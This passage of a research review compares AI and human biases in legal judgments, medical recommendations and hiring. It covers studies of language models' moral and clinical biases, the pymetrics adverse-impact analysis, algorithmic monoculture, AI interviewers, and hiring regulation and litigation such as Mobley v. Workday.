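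People tend to see someone who has been wronged as more moral, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. In Liu's test, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. In the human research, being a victim raised character ratings by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. It raised the models' ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points, so the models showed this bias at least as strongly as people do.

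The models did better on the halo effect, in which an irrelevant advantage such as prestige colors a judgment.

| What changed | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company instead of an ordinary one, sued for discrimination | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| A doctor instead of a receptionist, convicted of embezzlement | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
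| An expert witness from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence 1.5 points higher out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher |

The human figure for companies comes from an analysis of actual cases, in which prestigious companies may have differed from others in more than prestige. The models' answers were also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded from $20 million to $325 million in the company case.

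People also judge a sexual assault victim less favorably if she had at first consented to intimacy, by 0.9 points in the research that Liu cites. Two versions of ChatGPT rated the victim 9.0 whether or not she had at first consented, but 9 was the top of the scale, so the scale may have hidden a difference in how they judged her. The other three models refused to rate at least one of the two cases.

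### Doctors and chatbots

Early comparisons in medicine used chatbots that are now obsolete. In May 2023, Kim, Cai and colleagues entered 19 published case descriptions into ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard (*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, 2023). They changed the patient's gender, race or social position and compared the chatbots' answers with those of clinicians in earlier studies.

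The chatbots' recommendations sometimes differed by patient group when clinicians' recommendations hardly did. For men with blocked heart arteries, a clot-dissolving treatment was recommended by 52% of clinicians who saw a Black patient and 48% of those who saw a White one. One chatbot recommended it for the White man but not the Black man, and the other gave no definite recommendation for any patient.

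In other cases the chatbots and clinicians leaned the same way. About 43% of clinicians recommended the drug isotretinoin for a man with severe acne, and 24% recommended it for a woman. Both chatbots put the drug first for the man but gave the woman only a list of options. Isotretinoin can cause birth defects, so some of this caution may have had a medical reason. Kim and colleagues recorded only one chatbot answer per version of each case, and a second run of the same version might have produced a different answer.

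Cognitive biases are systematic errors in reasoning that can occur without any prejudice against a group. AHRQ PSNet's *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024) summarizes a study by Wang and Redelmeier that tested models for ten such biases and found that some were larger than in practicing clinicians.

Newer evidence suggests that the wording of a medical record can affect the care models recommend. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine leading models on clinical cases written in neutral and in stigmatizing language, which casts doubt on patients or blames them. All nine recommended less intensive care when the language was stigmatizing, though the size of the effect varied by model and case. Earlier research had found the same tendency in clinicians. If doctors use such language more often about some racial groups than others, a model that ignored race could still recommend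 less intensive care for them.

The November 2026 audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested newer models on a well-documented disparity among US doctors, who treat the pain of Black and other minority patients less than that of White patients. In one experiment the audit cites, half of the White medical students and residents believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave lower ratings to a Black patient's pain.

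The audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several of the latest openly available models. They judged six invented emergency cases and 50 cases written by clinicians, with the patient's race and sex either stated or signaled by a name. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a significant difference. Every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10.

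The results for opioids are less conclusive. The smaller of the audit's two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid. For comparison, the audit cites a study that found an 11-point gap among emergency patients with similar pain, with 45% of women and 56% of men receiving an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

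No clinicians judged the audit's cases for comparison. Its results suggest that these models don't show a disparity found in hospitals, but doctors might also treat patients equally when they read short written cases with little at stake. Other research has found differences. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, models sometimes recommended different treatments for the same condition depending on a patient's social and demographic background.

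In these studies, the newest models lacked three human biases: leniency toward a likable party, reluctance to cap damages and, apparently, lower ratings of minority patients' pain. They did share people's response to stigmatizing notes, and the somewhat older models that Liu tested shared people's tendency to think better of victims. This may be because legal texts and post-training include explicit warnings against favoring a party or a race, whereas a doctor's skeptical phrase looks like information about the case, but nobody has tested this explanation.

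### Hiring with biased advice

A common safeguard against a biased model is to have a person make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each of several jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified: two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

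The researchers simulated the AI's advice, which let them control its bias. The moderate bias toward White candidates matched the average preference that three real language models had shown in a separate test, and the moderate bias toward the other candidates was equally strong. The table shows how often the AI's recommendations and the participants' choices favored White candidates.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
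|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favors White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favors the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Recommends only the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted extreme advice a little, but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

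These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. Since the four main candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by using the AI as a tie-breaker. The experiment did not test whether they would reject a better candidate because the AI recommended someone else. Participants also showed no clear racial preference without advice, unlike the employers in the field experiments, so it is unclear from these results whether neutral advice would make a biased recruiter fairer.

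Neither experience in hiring nor weaker implicit stereotypes detectably reduced the AI's influence on participants. Even people who rated its advice as poor largely followed it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, they became 45 points less likely to favor White candidates.

The most promising remedy was to have participants take an implicit association test before they screened the résumés. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reported that this reduced bias by 13%. In the paper, Wilson and colleagues describe a trend of about 13 points toward candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant, so the remedy needs further study.

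### Doctors and judges with advice

Good advice can improve professionals' decisions without making them more even-handed. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by either a White man or a Black woman using the same script. The doctors answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

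| Patient | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points for both patients, and the gap between them barely changed. The researchers emphasize that the advice did not make the gap worse. The direction of the gap was unexpected, because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. A researcher was watching the doctors this time, which may have made them more careful with the Black patient. With one case and 25 doctors per patient, the result is weak evidence about medicine in general.

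AI advice can make clinicians' diagnoses worse or fail to improve them. McKnight's Senior Living reports on a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Standard AI models made their diagnoses more accurate, but systematically biased ones made them less accurate. NEJM Journal Watch (2024) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not improve doctors' diagnoses, though Goh and colleagues note that the model did better on its own.

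Judges who receive risk scores seem harder to influence than the participants in the hiring experiment. The large randomized trial mentioned earlier found that the scores had little effect on whom judges detained, so they probably did not change racial disparities in detention much in those courts. That is evidence against both the hope that scores will correct judges' bias and the fear that judges will copy biased scores. Judges may be harder to influence because they see things in court that the score leaves out and have to answer for their decisions, whereas the online participants had four minutes and nothing at stake.

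Human reviewers and AI advice therefore did not reliably correct each other's biases, partly because a moderate bias is almost impossible to see in a single decision. A shortlist of two White candidates and one Black candidate looks unremarkable. A reviewer who sees one such list at a time cannot detect the pattern, but an employer who counts the recommendations over several hundred vacancies can.

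## Hiring systems in use

Counting recommendations over many vacancies can reveal a bias that no single shortlist shows, but vendors rarely let outsiders see the records. The largest exception is pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. It gave Bommasani and colleagues the records of about 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the results but not block publication.

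### Models trained on current employees

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. The models used only the game results, not applicants' names, résumés or stated race.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell apart two sets of players: at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and random people from the pymetrics database. The model then scored each new applicant from 0 to 1 on resemblance to the employees, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Because each position had about 2,400 applications, Bommasani and colleagues think employers were unlikely to consider the ones that weren't recommended any further.

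This training data is very narrow. A model of this kind learns what distinguishes one company's staff from other players, whether or not the difference helps anyone do the job. If most of the staff belong to one group, the model can treat a style of play common in that group as a sign of suitability. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, as guessing that behavior in the games served as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants inflate balloons that may pop, and someone who has been poor may approach risk differently from someone who hasn't. Bana emphasizes that the study has no evidence on causes.

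Pymetrics did try to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that it paid for, outside researchers confirmed that it had constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason for the remaining disparities is that later applicants differed from the people in the data used for these checks.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

The company's own published analysis had combined applications from many positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled their data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of White applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants was

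0.525 / 0.583 ≈ 0.90.

US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the difference with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, chosen to match the real pooled rates.

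| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 325 of 500 (65%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.08 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 283 of 500 (56.6%) | 0.71 |
| Both together | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 583 of 1,000 (58.3%) | 0.90 |

The finance employer's ratio is well below 0.8, and the gap is more than five times its standard error, but an audit of the pooled figures would miss this disparity. Pooling can also produce a low ratio when every employer recommends both groups at the same rate. This would happen if Black applicants mostly applied for jobs that rejected nearly everyone.

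Bommasani and colleagues tested each position for which enough applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's recommendation rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most recommended group and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent there |
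|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises to 136, or 17.6%. Adverse impact by gender was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

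If the models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most favored group in the 82 positions, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, or 29 for every 100 applications they sent there. This would have raised their pooled rate from 52.5% to about 60%, so the disparities in these few positions are large enough to account for the entire pooled gap. Few positions disfavored White applicants to a similar degree, so pooling mostly averaged the large gaps with smaller ones rather than canceling them with equally large gaps in the other direction.

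About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and between 49% and 57% of the positions, depending on the group, had too little data to test. The researchers therefore expect they undercounted the affected applications. Summaries of the study sometimes misstate the main figure. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) refers in its headline to over 25% of Black applicants, but 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

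The study measures adverse impact, which can prompt an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring process illegal. The researchers had no independent measure of which applicants would have done the jobs well, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

The study did not compare the tools with recruiters who judged the same applicants, so it does not support the statement in Stanford HAI's summary that the tools "increase racial bias." The nearest human figure it offers is from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which employers discriminated against distinctively Black names when filling 7% of the jobs. That figure comes from comparing equally qualified applicants, whereas the 10.6% includes any real differences between the people who applied.

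### Rejection from every position

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally hope that another will judge them differently, but this may be less likely if both use the same software. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms an *algorithmic monoculture*. Among the pymetrics applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions were not recommended for any, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

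If every position independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the expected shares would be much lower:

0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and also found significantly more applicants rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce. The figure for ten applications represents about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, while about 84% applied to one.

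Different employers shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score from both. Few applicants did this. More often, applicants got similar scores because different models gave similar weights to the same game results. Pymetrics stored and reused those results for 330 days, so poor results could affect a person's applications for nearly a year.

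The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, an experiment that nobody could repeat with human recruiters. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated applicants applying to more positions than they really had, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

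By contrast, rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment fitted the independent pattern. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those researchers designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and independent recruiters will often agree about a weak one. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half have a 64% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics rate, but the share rejected by four independent employers is

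(0.2⁴ + 0.64⁴) / 2 ≈ 8.5%.

Even without any shared software, this is close to the observed 10%. So some of the excess could reflect lasting differences between applicants that many recruiters would also have noticed. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of information on applicants' quality affects this finding.

Employers in the field experiment called back only about a quarter of applications, so about 29% of the fictitious applicants with four applications got no callbacks. Pymetrics recommended a larger share of applicants, but a recommendation only moved them to the next stage.

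### Whether uniform rejection is unfair

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the pymetrics researchers, argues that monoculture wrongs the people it shuts out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes her argument as drawing on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. On this view, people who never get past the software could reasonably reject a system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each company to add some randomness to its screening.

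Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets a job, and monoculture does not change the number of jobs. In their example, three candidates compete for one job at each of two companies, and the companies hire in turn. Candidate C has a one in three chance of missing out whether the companies share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or each use their own (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings). A shared ranking also does not mean that rejection by one company leads to rejection by the next, because the runner-up at the first becomes the top candidate at the second.

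The example assumes that companies fill all their vacancies from a complete ranking. The pymetrics models instead applied a cutoff, so the same person could fall below it at every company. Even then, employers would presumably hire somebody else, and total employment would not necessarily decrease.

But even when the number of jobs is fixed, the way companies rank applicants can affect how long the same people go without one. If companies hire from the same ranking every year, the person at the bottom may miss out every year, whereas different rankings would spread the rejections across more people. Bommasani and colleagues point out that long unemployment does more harm than short unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan note that companies often experiment with their algorithms, which would change a shared ranking over time. How much it would change is an empirical question, and the 330-day reuse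 of game results suggests that the change can be slow.

The effect of a monoculture on groups depends on the kind of bias. If every available algorithm ranked all members of some group last, a monoculture would certainly exclude an entire group, while a mixture of algorithms biased against different groups might give everyone a chance of being hired. If no algorithm were that extreme, a monoculture could not exclude an entire group, but an unlucky combination of different rankings still could. Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect a monoculture to exclude groups more often. They add that one shared algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. The pymetrics study is an example of such a check.

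They find a different objection more persuasive. Several independent algorithms can correct one another's errors and try unfamiliar kinds of candidates, whereas a single algorithm of the same quality tends to stick to familiar kinds. They think combining many algorithms into one could preserve these advantages, but are unsure whether that is practical. One vendor trains each client's model on data from that client's own staff, so the training data varies. The models' decisions were still correlated, perhaps because they all relied on the same few games.

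### An AI interviewer with human decision-makers

AI can also affect hiring without evaluating applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) tested an AI voice agent that only conducted interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for US and European companies. Of 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with the voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI.

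The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, and applicants knew when they were talking to an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's standardized test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
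| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Because assignment was random, these differences are good evidence that the AI interviews caused more hiring. The people hired after AI interviews were no worse at staying in the job, which is some evidence that recruiters were not just more lenient with applicants they had not interviewed. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of those interviewed by a person. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* reports that the retention advantage lasted up to four months. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found no loss of productivity.

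The researchers attribute the result mainly to consistency. The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, and its interviews varied less. This supports the claim that AI can be more consistent than people, at least when it follows a script. But in the available transcripts, 7% of the AI interviews failed for technical reasons, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine.

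In a survey of applicants, 5.98% of those interviewed by a person said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian citing this difference. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 22 reports in one group and 62 in the other, and only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. Feeling discriminated against is also different from losing an offer. The main results do not break down offers by gender or race, so they do not show whether AI interviews made hiring more equal. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG.

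### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with human recruiters, which the pymetrics study does not. It drew 3,296 applications to advertisements for real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews.

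The AI scored women and underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher than the recruiters did, and scored men, White applicants and Asian applicants lower. Shortlists based on the AI's scores included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants.

This disagreement could mean that the recruiters underrated women or that the AI overrated them, so Avery and colleagues looked at the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores also shifted with the time of day and depended too much on the applicant's first answer, while the AI's were steadier.

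These findings are among the best evidence in hiring that an AI tool can judge people more fairly than professionals do. However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If applicants encountered it again elsewhere, its scores would predict their careers partly because the tool had influenced those careers. Other employers' prejudices could also affect who had a good job a year later. And a tool can predict better overall without predicting better for every group.

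The interview format itself discouraged applicants. Requiring them to record answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were also 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews, so an employer that adopted both the format and the AI scoring might lose some women before the AI scored them.

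### What the law makes employers test

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was an early attempt to regulate hiring algorithms directly. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias by calculating impact ratios. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply combined data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official example appears to merge all of that data before calculating the ratios. Merging data this way produced the ratio of 0.90 for the pymetrics models. The researchers recommend testing each position separately.

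Compliance is also hard to check. Bommasani and colleagues cite research from 2024 that uses the term "null compliance" for this problem. Employers have discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so when an employer has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law did not apply.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classifies AI as high-risk by default if employers use it to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, or for decisions about promotion and dismissal. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for possible biases and allow for human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

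US federal law covers adverse impact in hiring under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A 2025 executive order challenged the idea that employers should be liable for disparities they did not intend, and Bommasani and colleagues consider its effect on future policy unclear.

Even with an accurate audit of every position, an employer could not know whether its software was fairer than its recruiters unless it calculated the same ratios for decisions that recruiters made without the software. Bana recommends letting a random subset of applicants bypass the software to see how they fare, which would also reveal which applicants the software wrongly rejects.

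### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring tools began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also claims that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

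In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The lawsuit alleges disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it could expose the company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

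A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has decided only that the allegations could violate the law if they are true. The June ruling therefore established that a software vendor, and not only the employer that uses its product, may have to answer such claims in court. The judge did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against Mobley or anyone else.

Mobley's rejections are weak evidence of bias on their own, because someone can fail to get 100 jobs for many reasons. Stronger evidence would be the software's recommendation rates by race, age and disability for each position, like the racial figures from pymetrics. If the case produces such figures, they could show whether the software disadvantaged some groups.
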